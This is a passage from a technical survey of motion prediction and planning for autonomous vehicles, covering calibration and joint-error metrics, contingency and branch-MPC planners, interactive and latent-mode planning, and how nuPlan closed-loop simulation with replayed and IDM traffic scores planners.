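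ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

|Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc is the fraction of them that came true, and conf is their average confidence. If a model gives turns a probability of 25% and 10% of the cars turn, that bin has a gap of 15 percentage points.

A model can be well calibrated without distinguishing cars that will turn from cars that won't. If 10% of cars turn at a junction, a model that gives every car a 10% chance of turning is perfectly calibrated, even if it ignores turn signals. Measured calibration also depends on how the predicted probabilities are binned, and it isn't obvious when a predicted trajectory should count as correct. Cui and colleagues check how often each mode is the best match to the recording. But if several near-identical modes go straight, they split the matches between them, so each can have a low chance of being the best match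 even when the car is almost certain to go straight.

### Which benchmarks use which scores

The Argoverse horizons below come from *Motion Forecasting in Continuous Driving* (2024), and the nuScenes scores come from the leaderboard page *Trajectory Prediction On Nuscenes*. Waymo's recordings have ten positions per second, but entries to its contest contain only two per second, or 16 per trajectory.

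| Benchmark | Horizon | Trajectories | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 3 s | 6 | minADE, minFDE, miss rate, Brier-minFDE |
| Argoverse 2 | 6 s | 1 and 6 | Brier-minFDE for ranking; also minADE, minFDE, miss rate |
| nuScenes | 6 s | 1, 5 and 10 | minADE, minFDE, miss rate, off-road rate |
| Waymo motion prediction | 8 s | 6 | Soft mAP for ranking, then miss rate |
| Waymo interaction prediction | 8 s | 6 joint | Soft mAP for ranking, then miss rate |
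| ETH/UCY (pedestrians) | 4.8 s | 20 | minADE, minFDE |

Waymo scores each forecast at 3, 5 and 8 seconds and averages the results. A minADE over ten trajectories and 6 seconds isn't comparable to one over six trajectories and 8 seconds, even for the same model.

### Joint errors

Marginal scores choose the best trajectory for each agent separately, so they can combine the car from one predicted future with the pedestrian from another. Joint scores choose a single future for everyone. For N agents, the two final errors differ only in the order of the minimum and the average:

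minFDE = (1/N) Σₙ minₖ FDEₙ,ₖ

joint FDE = minₖ (1/N) Σₙ FDEₙ,ₖ

Suppose the oncoming car at the junction turns while the pedestrian waits on the kerb, and a model predicts these two futures:

| Predicted future | Car's error | Pedestrian's error | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car turns, pedestrian steps out | 0 m | 3 m | 1.5 m |
| Car goes straight, pedestrian waits | 10 m | 0 m | 5 m |

The marginal minFDE is zero, although neither future matches what happened. The joint error of 1.5 metres reveals the mistake, but the future with the lowest joint error is the one where the car hits the pedestrian. This is why researchers often report a collision rate as well. Waymo's version, the overlap rate, checks only the most confident forecast.

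Weng and colleagues rescored seven published predictors on pedestrian recordings, with 20 samples each, and found joint errors about twice as large as marginal ones. The two measures also ranked the predictors differently. MemoNet had the lowest marginal ADE, at 0.219 metres against 0.233 for AgentFormer, but its joint ADE was higher than AgentFormer's, at 0.428 metres against 0.384. When the team added a joint term to AgentFormer's training loss, its joint ADE fell by 7% but its marginal ADE rose to 0.245 metres, so the change would have looked harmful if only marginal error had been measured.

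Joint error rises with crowd size partly because there are more combinations of paths to match. AgentFormer's joint ADE was only 7% higher than its marginal ADE in the recordings that averaged 1.4 people, but more than twice as high in those that averaged 25.7. If 25 people each chose independently between two paths, there would be more than 33 million combinations, and 20 samples would almost never match all 25 people at once. A high joint error in a crowd therefore doesn't prove that a model represents interactions between people poorly.

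Waymo scores only two interacting agents to keep the problem manageable. Ettinger and colleagues trained two versions of a simple model on such pairs, one that forecast each agent separately and one that forecast both jointly. Both versions had a joint minADE of 0.65 metres at 3 seconds, but at 8 seconds joint training reduced it from 4.16 to 3.81 metres.

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) reports that most methods still predict each agent's future separately (marginal prediction) because it is simpler. Six modes for each of eight agents combine into about 1.7 million joint futures. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) adds that joint errors are hard to interpret because they measure interaction only indirectly. A more direct approach is to sort joint futures by type of interaction, such as which agent goes first, and count how often a model predicts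 the right type.

### Unseen datasets and crowded leaderboards

Benchmarks usually test a predictor on recordings from the dataset it trained on, collected with the same sensors in the same cities. UniTraj, released in 2024, converts several datasets to a common format so that researchers can train on some and test on others. Bouzidi and colleagues used it to train predictors on nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo and Shifts and test them on nuPlan. The "Mini" versions of these predictors have 74% to 86% fewer parameters than the full versions.

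| Model | minADE₆, training datasets | minADE₆, nuPlan | minADE₆, 50 interactive nuPlan scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.64 m | 0.94 m |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.64 m | 0.98 m |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.57 m | 0.87 m |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 m | 0.57 m | 0.88 m |

On nuPlan as a whole, the full-size models lost their lead of 3 to 4 centimetres, which suggests that they had partly overfitted to the training datasets. Accuracy fell less than in earlier cross-dataset studies, which Bouzidi and colleagues attribute to the variety of the training data. In *DeepUrban*, Selzer and Flohr (2026) found that adding drone recordings of a busy Munich junction to nuScenes training data cut the ADE for vehicles by up to 44% when only one trajectory was scored.

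The 50 interactive scenes come from non-reactive simulations, and the errors on them are about 50% larger than on nuPlan overall. These scenes are harder, and the ego vehicle may also leave its recorded path, so the figures don't show how much each factor contributes to the increase.

The top leaderboard entries differ little in prediction error. Bouzidi and colleagues reported in 2025 that less than 15 centimetres separated the top 100 entries on Argoverse 2, and 8 centimetres separated the top 20 on Waymo. Among recent models, only about a centimetre separates DeMo, DONUT and MoCAR on Argoverse 2. By comparison, Wayformer's minFDE rose from 1.07 metres on its training datasets to 1.23 metres on nuPlan. A small lead on one leaderboard is therefore weak evidence that a predictor would do better in a new city. On Waymo, entries with similar distance errors can still differ in soft mAP, which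 determines their rank.

### Scores that take the planner into account

None of these scores depends on where the ego vehicle is going. Planning KL divergence does. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced it for object detectors, the software that finds other road users in sensor data. A neural planner, trained on human driving, outputs a probability distribution over the ego vehicle's future position x. It runs once with the true objects o* and once with the detected objects ô, and the score adds up the differences over the future time steps Δ:

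PKL = Σ_Δ KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | o*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | ô) )

If the planner has a 90% probability of stopping given the true objects but 50% given the detected ones, that step adds 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) notes that a perfect detector scores 0.

One could score a predictor in the same way, by comparing the plan made from its forecasts with the plan made from the recorded futures. But even a predictor with correct probabilities could not get a perfect score. If it correctly gave the turn a 10% chance, the plan would be more cautious than one made from the recorded future, in which the car went straight, and the score would count that caution as an error.

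Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, raise another objection, which is that the result depends on one particular planner. If the score gets worse, the cause could be the planner. Most real systems also plan by search or optimisation, without a neural planner. Their alternative needs only a cost function c, which they learn from human driving and which includes terms for staying in lane, making progress and keeping clear of others. The gradient of c with respect to agent a's predicted positions shows how strongly a small change in that forecast would affect the cost of the ego vehicle's plan. They use its size, gₐ, to weight an ordinary error:

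PI-ADE = (1/N) Σₐ f(gₐ) · ADEₐ

In a simulated head-on encounter, two forecasts had the same average displacement error (ADE) of 0.075. The forecast that veered into the ego vehicle's path had a sensitivity of 0.90, the one that veered away had 0.21, and the recorded path had 0.57. Weighting each error by f = 1 + max(0, gₐ − g_recorded), where gₐ is the forecast's sensitivity and g_recorded is the recorded path's, multiplies the first error by 1.33 and leaves the second unchanged.

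On nuScenes, Ivanovic and Pavone found that the most likely forecasts from Trajectron++ were most accurate for the vehicles that mattered most to the plan, so an ordinary average somewhat understated how useful the model would be. They also found that distance was a poor guide to importance, because the closest agents were often pedestrians on the pavement who had no effect on the car.

However, the weight in the head-on example increases the penalty for false alarms but not for missed threats. If predictor A forecasts that the oncoming car will stay in its lane but the car turns across the ego vehicle's path, the forecast would probably have a lower sensitivity than the recorded path. The weight would then stay at 1, and the most dangerous error at the junction would count no more than a harmless one of the same size. Ivanovic and Pavone also didn't test whether predictors with better weighted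 scores lead to better driving.

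## Planning with several predicted futures

How much a forecast helps depends on how the planner uses it. A planner can plan for only one of the predicted futures, prepare for the worst of them, weight them by probability, or delay the decision until it is clear which one is happening.

### Five ways to use the same forecast

At the junction, the oncoming car has a 90% probability of going straight and a 10% probability of turning across the ego vehicle's path. Suppose the ego vehicle has three options, scored here with invented penalties. Continuing at the same speed has a penalty of 0 if the car goes straight and 100 if it turns. Braking now has a penalty of 4, for the delay and discomfort. Coasting for a second has a penalty of 1, plus another 6 if the car then turns, because the ego vehicle has to brake harder.

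| Plan | Car goes straight | Car turns | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Brake now | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coast, then brake only if the turn appears | 1 | 7 | 1.6 |

A planner that uses only the likeliest mode assumes the car will go straight, so it continues. It calculates a cost of 0, but the true expected cost is 10. A worst-case planner uses only the costs for the turn and brakes now, and it would do so even if the turn had a probability of one in a million. A planner that minimises expected cost but must commit to a single plan also brakes, because braking has an expected cost of 4, compared with 10 for continuing. It would continue if the probability of the turn were below 4%.

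Another approach is to limit the probability of a collision. With a limit of 5%, the planner rules out continuing, so the car brakes. If the turn had a probability of 3%, the same planner would let the car continue, no matter how severe the crash would be.

Coasting is a contingency plan, with one shared opening action and a separate continuation for each future. It has the lowest expected cost, assuming the turn becomes visible within that second, while there is still room to brake. If the ego vehicle notices the turn in time with probability q and otherwise hits the car, the expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × [6q + 100(1 − q)] = 11 − 9.4q. Coasting then has a lower expected cost than braking now only if q is above about 74%.

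The plan is less sensitive to the probability of the turn. If the turn is sure to be visible in time, coasting is the best option for any probability between about 1% and 50%. A predictor that gave the turn a probability of 25% instead of the correct 10% would therefore lead to the same decision, but omitting the turn would change it.

A planner that uses only the likeliest mode acts the same whether or not the predictor includes the less likely turn. Suppose one predictor outputs only the straight path and another outputs both paths with the right probabilities. The better predictor reduces the average minFDE from 1 metre to zero, but the planner discards the turn and continues in both cases. Frequent replanning helps because the car will brake once the turn becomes the likelier mode, but it will start slowing down a second later than it could have.

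Real planners often combine these approaches. *RACP* (2024), for example, describes a contingency planner that limits risk and updates the probabilities of the modes during the drive. Without these updates, the planner drove less efficiently. A more general method is to plan with a partially observable Markov decision process, which accounts for everything the car might observe later. *CogDrive* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as easy to interpret but computationally demanding in heavy traffic.

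### LookOut: a shared first second

Cui, Casas and colleagues (2021), in *LookOut*, turned the contingency idea into a planner that uses learned predictions. It chooses the short-term action τ that minimises

maxᵢ c(τ, Yᵢ) + Σᵢ p(Yᵢ) g(x_τ, Yᵢ),

where Yᵢ is a predicted future for the whole scene, c is the cost of an action, and x_τ is the ego vehicle's state when the action ends. The function g is the cost of the best continuation from that state if Yᵢ is what happens. The opening action therefore has to be acceptable in the worst case, while the continuations count in proportion to their probability. For coasting at the junction, this gives 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6. LookOut tries about 240 opening actions, with about 260 continuations for each.

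Its predictor is a CVAE with a trained sampler similar to AgentFormer's, but training adds a reward for futures that call for different ego plans. Without this reward, the sampler could use up its samples on variations in the path of a car that is driving away.

In simulation, LookOut collided in 7.9% of runs and travelled 63 metres on average. With the same predictions but a planner that chooses a single plan to minimise expected cost, the collision rate rose to 12.8% and the average distance fell to 56 metres. These percentages fit 13 and 21 collisions in 164 runs, so chance could account for a good part of the difference. Removing the reward for planning-relevant futures raised the collision rate to 11.0%, and treating all futures as equally likely raised it to 9.1%.

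The single-plan planner had more collisions when predictions were more varied. Collisions occurred in 8.5% of runs with a plain CVAE, but in 14.6% and 17.1% with two versions trained to produce more diverse samples. Cui and colleagues attribute this to variation that is excessive or irrelevant to the ego vehicle. The planner's single plan has to be a compromise between all the predicted futures, including implausible ones.

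### Contouring control with one predicted path

LookOut picks from a list of sampled trajectories. Other planners solve for the trajectory directly using model predictive control (MPC), which plans a few seconds of steering and acceleration, carries out the first step and then plans again. *Motion Planning under Uncertainty* (Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues, 2024) starts from model predictive contouring control (MPCC), a version of MPC that follows a reference path without a fixed timetable. The controller plans 40 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

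In each cycle, a predictor (here MTR) supplies several trajectories for every nearby agent, and the planner keeps only the most probable one. It then searches for the control inputs u, which are the rate of change of acceleration (jerk) and the rate of steering. A simple model of the car's motion converts these into positions and speeds. Alongside the car, the planner moves a reference point down the path at a speed v, which it also chooses. The cost of step k is

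Jₖ = eₖᵀ Q eₖ − q vₖ + uₖᵀ R uₖ,

where Q, q and R are weights. The vector e contains the contouring error, which is the car's sideways distance from the path, and the lag error, which is how far the car is ahead of or behind the reference point. The middle term rewards progress, and the last one penalises jerky driving.

Two further parts keep the car away from other agents. Hard constraints forbid positions that overlap with a predicted agent, and an extra cost proportional to

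exp(−(Δx/l)² − (Δy/w)²)

discourages the planner from going close, where l and w are generous estimates of the agent's length and width. Directly in front of the agent, this cost is 37% of its peak at a distance of l and 2% at twice that distance.

On its most likely path, the oncoming car stays in its own lane at the junction. This path violates no constraint and adds little penalty, so the ego vehicle keeps its speed.

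### Adding branches

The branching version gives each selected future s its own states z and inputs u, and minimises

Σₛ πₛ Σₖ J(zₖ,ₛ, uₖ,ₛ), subject to uₖ,ᵢ = uₖ,ⱼ for all branches i, j and all k ≤ k_b,

where πₛ is the probability of the branch. Each branch only has to avoid the agents as they move in its own future. The condition on u forces all the branches to begin with the same inputs, because the car can't yet tell which future it is in. After step k_b they may differ.

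If k_b covers the whole horizon, a single plan has to be safe in every predicted future, which makes the car overcautious. If it covers only the first step, the planner treats all uncertainty as resolved within a tenth of a second, and the car brakes too late.

Bouzidi and colleagues estimate k_b from the predictions, using the Bhattacharyya distance between two modes. When both modes are one-dimensional Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means d apart, this is

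B = d² / (8σ²).

With σ = 1 metre, modes 1 metre apart have a distance B of 0.125, and modes 4 metres apart have a distance of 2. The branches separate at the first step where B passes a threshold. The planner therefore estimates when the turn will be visible instead of assuming it will be within a second, but the estimate depends on the predicted spreads being accurate. A model that predicts overly narrow Gaussians, as AutoBots' entropy penalty encourages, would make the branches separate too early.

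The team tested the planner at an intersection where another car had the right of way and would either turn off or cross the ego vehicle's path. The predictor at first gave turning off the higher probability. The branching planner estimated that the two futures would become distinguishable after 0.8 seconds and braked slightly until then. When the other car crossed, model predictive contouring control (MPCC) with only one predicted future needed emergency braking. When the other car turned off, a planner that had to use one plan for all the futures slowed down for much longer than necessary.

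### Grouping futures by the room they leave

Branches quickly become expensive, because each extra agent multiplies the number of combined futures. Keeping only the most probable ones could drop a rare but dangerous turn. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, instead group predictions according to where they leave the ego vehicle room to drive:

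1. For each predicted mode, the planner computes which positions the ego vehicle could reach at each step, given its acceleration limits, and removes those that other agents would occupy. What remains can split into several corridors, such as passing before or after a crossing car.
2. It keeps the corridor with the largest area and stores the others as backups.
3. It compares the corridors of different modes. At each step, the overlap γₖ is the area they share divided by the area they cover together, and the overall similarity is the product Γ = Πₖ γₖ.
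4. If Γ is above a threshold, it merges the two corridors into the area they share and adds up their probabilities. Each remaining corridor becomes a branch.
5. It calculates the last moment at which the car could still follow either branch. If the futures won't be distinguishable by then, it switches to a more cautious backup corridor where one exists.

The product makes the comparison strict. Corridors that overlap by 98% at all 41 time points have a similarity of 0.44, and at 95% the similarity falls to 0.12. If the overlap is zero at even one time point, the similarity is zero and the corridors stay separate.

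In a busy intersection with 12 other road users, the optimisation had no feasible solution without the check in the last step. The planner needed 1.7 seconds to determine which predicted future was happening, but it could keep both corridors open for only 0.9 seconds. It therefore chose a more cautious corridor over the faster one and completed the turn.

Corridors also require fewer constraints. With 12 agents, 40 steps and two branches, the 2024 planner has 3,040 constraints for agents and road edges. The corridor version has 320, and this number does not depend on how many agents there are.

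The team simulated 100 merges with three other vehicles, which followed a standard formula for how drivers keep their distance. A merge counted as aborted if the car failed to find a way in.

| Planner | Success | Aborted | Collision | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPCC, likeliest mode | 87% | 7% | 6% | 36 ms |
| One plan for four modes | 87% | 13% | 0% | 64 ms |
| Branching, four likeliest modes | 92% | 7% | 1% | 233 ms |
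| Branching, 2024 version | 92% | 6% | 2% | 105 ms |
| Branching with corridors, two branches | 96% | 4% | 0% | 64 ms |

With 100 runs, the difference between 96 and 92 successes could easily be chance, but the difference between six collisions and none probably isn't. Adding a third branch did not increase the number of successes.

Merging corridors lets the planner account for every predicted mode in principle, but in these tests it used at most two or three branches and dropped the least probable groups when there were more, so it could still ignore a rare turn. Bouzidi and colleagues later used both the one-mode planner and the corridor version to compare predictors in *Closing the Loop*.

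Other recent designs keep the shared opening but avoid a large tree. *CogDrive*'s shared opening lasts longer than one planning cycle, so the car replans before the branches separate. *OccDriver* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a planner on maps of which areas other agents may occupy. For the first part of the horizon, the training loss penalises plans that come close to anywhere an interacting agent might go when each agent is considered separately. After that, it penalises only plans that come close to areas occupied in a consistent future for the whole scene. The network thus learns a form of contingency planning and doesn't need to build a tree while driving.

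### Plans that influence other drivers

LookOut and the contouring-control planners treat the probabilities of the predicted futures as fixed, but other drivers react to the ego vehicle. *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (Chen, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) makes the probability of each branch depend on the ego plan. In its overtaking test, the other car could keep its speed, slow down or change into the ego vehicle's lane. A hand-written formula gave a low probability to any choice that would bring that car too close to the ego vehicle.

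The planner could then lower its expected cost either by driving better within each branch or by making the high-cost branches less likely. The ego vehicle first edged forward. After 2.5 seconds the predicted probability of a lane change was very low, and the ego vehicle overtook. A planner that had to avoid every possible trajectory got stuck behind the other vehicle. The manoeuvre depends on the formula being right, because a driver who hasn't seen the ego vehicle won't be deterred by it.

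Chen and colleagues also made the planner's caution adjustable. The planner can minimise the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At the junction, this value is 4 for braking now and 1 + 0.6/α for coasting, as long as α is at least 0.1. With α = 0.5, the value for coasting is 2.2, so coasting is the better plan, but for any α below 0.2 the car brakes immediately. In the overtaking test, the ego vehicle overtook with α = 0.9 and stayed behind with α = 0.1.

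Learned models can replace the hand-written formula. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) defines the task as predicting what another agent will do if the ego vehicle takes a particular action. For an ego plan E, the model estimates p(Y | X, E) instead of p(Y | X). *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) minimises the expected cost under such a distribution, so the forecast changes with every plan the optimiser tries. *INTERACT* (2026) argues that accurate predictors have improved interactive planning only marginally, partly because most of them don't account for the ego vehicle's plan. It conditions SMART, a motion-token model, on that plan without retraining.

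### Correlation and cause

A model trained on recordings learns which actions occur together, and this can differ from what would happen if the ego vehicle chose an action. Human drivers often speed up because someone is already yielding to them. From the recordings alone, the model may wrongly predict that others will yield if the ego vehicle speeds up.

Suppose that in 100 recorded encounters the other driver was going to yield in 50, and the recording car's driver could tell from a wave or a slight hesitation. The recording car sped up in 45 of those 50 encounters and in 5 of the 50 where the other driver wasn't going to yield. The other driver therefore yielded in 45 of the 50 encounters where the recording car sped up, so a model that doesn't receive the cue will predict a 90% chance of yielding if the ego vehicle speeds up. But if speeding up has no influence on the other driver, the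 true chance is 50%, and the planner underestimates the risk that the other driver won't yield by a factor of five.

If the input included the cue, the model could attribute the yielding to the right cause, but typical inputs leave out some cues, such as gestures and wheel angles. Predicting step by step, as MotionLM does, keeps other agents from reacting to a part of the plan that hasn't happened yet. It doesn't remove this problem, because the human's acceleration at one moment still reflects a cue that the model never saw. Varying the ego vehicle's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the other drivers would give better evidence, though this is much easier in a simulator than on a public road.

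Some planners assume that the ego vehicle causes any change in another driver's behavior. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) predicts what the driver would do if the ego vehicle were absent and attributes any difference from that prediction to the ego vehicle. The paper acknowledges that the driver may instead be braking for a car three places ahead, but defends the assumption as a useful approximation.

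### Optimism over latent variables

A planner can also overestimate its influence when it uses latent variables. In a joint model of the scene, the latent variable z determines what every road user does, including the ego vehicle. A planner that searches for the value of z with the best outcome therefore chooses the other drivers' behaviour as well as its own. At the junction, it would pick the value for which the ego vehicle continues and the oncoming car goes straight, with an apparent cost of 0.

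To avoid this, the planner has to choose only the ego vehicle's latent variable z₀ and average over those of the other agents:

- **Optimistic:** maximise the reward R(z₀, z₁, …, zₙ) over all the variables.
- **Correct:** maximise E[R(z₀, z₁, …, zₙ)] over z₀ alone, where z₁, …, zₙ follow their predicted probabilities.

The error grows with the number of agents. If each of ten drivers independently yields with 90% probability, all ten yield only 35% of the time, but an optimistic planner can always select that outcome.

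*Offline Learning for Stochastic Multi-Agent Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Villaflor, 2024), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, devotes a chapter to this bias. The chapter's model separates what the car can choose from what it can't by using one decoder for the ego vehicle's actions and another for the resulting states and rewards.

### Latent modes as ways of reacting

In *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving*, Villaflor, Yang and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to dense traffic. They train an ordinary winner-takes-all Transformer predictor with eight modes per vehicle. At planning time, they use only the first step of each predicted trajectory, move all the vehicles forward by that step and run the model again. Each mode then represents a driving style, such as cautious or assertive, and a vehicle in that mode can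 respond when the ego vehicle pulls out.

For each of the eight ego modes, the planner runs eight simulations. In each simulation, it samples a mode for every other vehicle from the predicted probabilities. It then averages the rewards for each ego mode and follows the mode with the highest average. Every vehicle keeps its mode throughout a simulation, so the planner runs only 64 simulations. If the ego mode could change at every step, ten steps would allow more than a billion sequences.

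The team tested the planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 200 merges into dense traffic:

| Planner | Success | Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive planning over modes | 96.5% | 2.2% |
| Same model, other vehicles' paths fixed in advance | 78.3% | 20.5% |
| Same approach with a CVAE's continuous latent variables | 71.8% | 24.3% |
| Following the most probable ego mode | 50.2% | 46.5% |
| Best rule-based driver used to collect the data | 85.5% | 1.5% |

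When the other vehicles' paths were fixed, the planner couldn't predict that anyone would make room, so it often waited indefinitely. The rule-based driver rarely got stuck but crashed in 13% of merges. Villaflor and colleagues suspect that the CVAE did worse because a limited number of random samples didn't cover all the relevant behaviours.

On Longest6, a set of longer CARLA routes, the gain was much smaller. The planner's driving score was 51.0 (standard error 1.2), compared with 48.4 (standard error 2.6) for following the most probable ego mode. The planner completed more of each route but committed slightly more infractions.

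These results probably understate the causal problem. The training data came from a rule-based driver with randomly chosen settings, so much of the variation in its behaviour was unrelated to the intentions of others. The same simulator also controlled the other vehicles in both training and testing. Data recorded from human drivers would lack both advantages.

### MISTY: a latent space for the ego plan

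Variational autoencoders (VAEs) can also help generate plans for the ego vehicle. In *MISTY*, Xing, Ke and colleagues (2026) first train a VAE to compress human driving trajectories into 32 numbers. They then train a separate network to turn the encoded scene and random noise into ego trajectories in a single pass. To make these trajectories realistic but varied, the training loss pulls their VAE encodings towards those of valid human trajectories and pushes them away from one another. The VAE is used only in training, so it adds nothing to the run time.

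On the road, MISTY would generate up to 1,024 candidate plans at a time. A refinement step inspired by the rule-based planner PDM-Closed discards plans that collide or leave the drivable area, then ranks the rest by progress, safety and comfort. The table gives nuPlan driving scores out of 100 for a standard set of scenes and a harder set.

| Planner | Standard, non-reactive | Standard, reactive | Hard, non-reactive | Hard, reactive |
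|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISTY without refinement | 78.88 | 82.25 | 70.64 | 75.82 |
| MISTY with refinement | 91.24 | 90.70 | 80.32 | 82.21 |
| Diffusion Planner without refinement | 89.19 | 82.93 | 75.67 | 68.56 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | 94.80 | 91.75 | 78.87 | 82.00 |

With refinement, MISTY had the best scores in the paper's comparison on the hard scenes, but it led Diffusion Planner by only 0.21 points in reactive simulation. Refinement added between 6 and 12 points. MISTY's clearer advantage over Diffusion Planner is speed. Encoding the scene and generating the plans takes 10.1 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card, or about 99 runs per second, compared with about 13 for Diffusion Planner and about 97 for PlanTF, an older planner that scored lower than refined MISTY.

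The VAE's contribution is harder to judge. Xing and colleagues show that it groups similar manoeuvres much more tightly than raw coordinates or a simpler compression method do. But they trained it with manoeuvre labels, which would encourage such grouping, and they report no driving score for a version of MISTY without the VAE.

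## Setting up a closed-loop test

A closed-loop test needs a simulator, a set of scenarios, a model of the other road users, a controller to carry out the plans, and a replanning rate. Changing any of these can change the same planner's score. For example, Diffusion Planner without refinement scored about 6 points lower on nuPlan's standard scenes in reactive simulation than in non-reactive simulation.

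### nuPlan

nuPlan builds its simulations from recorded drives. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe a dataset of 1,282 hours of manual driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, in which they identified 73 types of scenario. A simulation normally lasts 15 seconds. The planner receives a map, the state of the traffic lights and the tracks of other road users. Like those in Waymo's dataset, the tracks are cleaner than a moving car's would be, and adding noise to them lowered the score of one learned planner, UrbanDriver, from 0.67 to 0.64.

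The closed-loop score for one scenario is

score = Πᵢ mᵢ × (Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ),

where each m is a multiplier that penalises a serious failure, and each s is a score between 0 and 1 with weight w.

| Component | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | Multiplier of 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Staying in the drivable area | Multiplier of 0 or 1 |
| Making some progress | Multiplier of 0 or 1 |
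| Driving in the right direction | Multiplier of 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| Time to collision | Weight 5 |
| Progress along the route | Weight 5 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | Weight 4 |
| Comfort | Weight 2 |

A car that gets 80% for progress and full marks on everything else scores (5 + 5 × 0.8 + 4 + 2)/16 ≈ 0.94. If it causes a collision with another vehicle, its total score is 0.

The overall score is the average over all scenarios, so a 0.90 could mean nine perfect drives and a crash, or ten drives that were all a little slow. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) distinguishes these cases by also reporting the share of scenarios with a score above zero, which would be 90% in the first case and 100% in the second.

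### Controller and replanning rate

A nuPlan planner outputs a series of positions and headings, and nothing forces them to be physically possible. If the simulator simply moved the car to each position, a planner could avoid a crash by jumping sideways. nuPlan therefore provides a controller, a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which chooses the steering and acceleration that keep tracking errors small without excessive effort. A simple model of the car then works out where it goes. In this model, the heading θ changes at the rate

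dθ/dt = (v/L) tan δ,

where v is the speed, L the distance between the axles and δ the steering angle. At 10 metres per second, a car with axles 3 metres apart and its wheels turned by 5 degrees changes heading by about 17 degrees per second.

By default, the planner produces a new plan ten times a second, or 150 plans per scenario. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that closed-loop scores agreed better with open-loop ones when the planner ran twice a second, probably because errors had fewer chances to build up and the controller was steadier. However, a low rate may hide jumps in the predictor's forecasts from one moment to the next, since the car acts on fewer of them. It can also delay the car's response by up to half a second when the oncoming car starts to turn.

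### Replayed traffic

In non-reactive simulation, the replayed traffic is realistic only until the ego vehicle does something the human driver didn't. Suppose the human drove straight through the junction at a steady speed, with another car 8 metres behind. A planner that allows for the oncoming car turning might decelerate at 1 metre per second squared for four seconds. That puts the ego vehicle ½ × 1 × 4² = 8 metres behind the human's position, and the replayed car runs into it. Caesar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the vast majority of interventions in this kind of simulation happened because other agents didn't react.

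nuPlan's score doesn't treat rear-end collisions into the ego vehicle as its fault, which stops most of these false crashes from counting. It also means that a planner can brake hard for no reason and lose little when another car hits it. The Cruise robotaxi that stopped in a junction in 2022 would probably have avoided the collision penalty too.

Replay can also make a planner look better than it is. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the ego vehicle's human driver merge, the replayed car slows down in every simulation, even when the planner's approach would give a real driver no reason to.

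### The Intelligent Driver Model

In nuPlan's reactive mode, other vehicles follow the centre of their lane and set their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from traffic research that dates from 2000:

a = a_max [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(a_max b))

The acceleration a depends on the vehicle's speed v, its desired speed v₀, the gap s to the vehicle ahead and the speed Δv at which that gap closes. The desired gap s\* includes a minimum distance s₀ and a time gap T. The parameter b is a comfortable braking rate.

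Suppose a car is driving at 10 metres per second with a desired speed of 15, and a_max = 1, b = 2, s₀ = 2 and T = 1.5. If the vehicle ahead is 20 metres away and moving at the same speed, the desired gap is 17 metres and the acceleration is 1 − 0.20 − 0.72 ≈ 0.08 metres per second squared, so the car barely changes speed. If the ego vehicle then merges 8 metres ahead at 8 metres per second, the desired gap rises to 24 metres and the formula gives −8.3, which is emergency braking.

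A human driver would probably have seen the ego vehicle drifting towards the lane and slowed down earlier. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025), in *When Planners Meet Reality*, point out that IDM vehicles can't react to anyone in an adjacent lane, which makes it hard to test interactive driving. Even in reactive mode, nuPlan replays the recorded paths of pedestrians and cyclists, so the pedestrian at the side street steps out at the same moment whatever the ego vehicle does.

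A planner that uses the same formula may also have an advantage, since it makes the right assumptions about how others will drive. Karnchanachari and colleagues raise this concern about their own IDM planner, which had the highest closed-loop scores among their baselines. Its score rose from 0.73 in replayed traffic to 0.76 in IDM traffic. But their simplest planner, which only drives straight ahead at constant speed, also improved, from 0.32 to 0.37. Part of the IDM planner's gain may therefore come from other cars no longer driving into the ego vehicle, which would help any planner.

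Learned planners tend to lose points instead. *CaRL* (2025) attributes this to their training, in which they saw only recorded traffic.

### Why the human driver scores 94 or 80

One way to check a simulator is to make the ego vehicle repeat exactly what the human driver did. Dauner and colleagues report that this scores 94 with non-reactive traffic and 80 with reactive traffic on Val14, a standard set of nuPlan scenarios.

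With non-reactive traffic, the simulation is almost a copy of the recording, so real human driving scores roughly 94 on nuPlan. The six lost points could come from actual faults, such as speeding, or from errors in the labels, so a planner that scores 95 hasn't necessarily driven better than a person.

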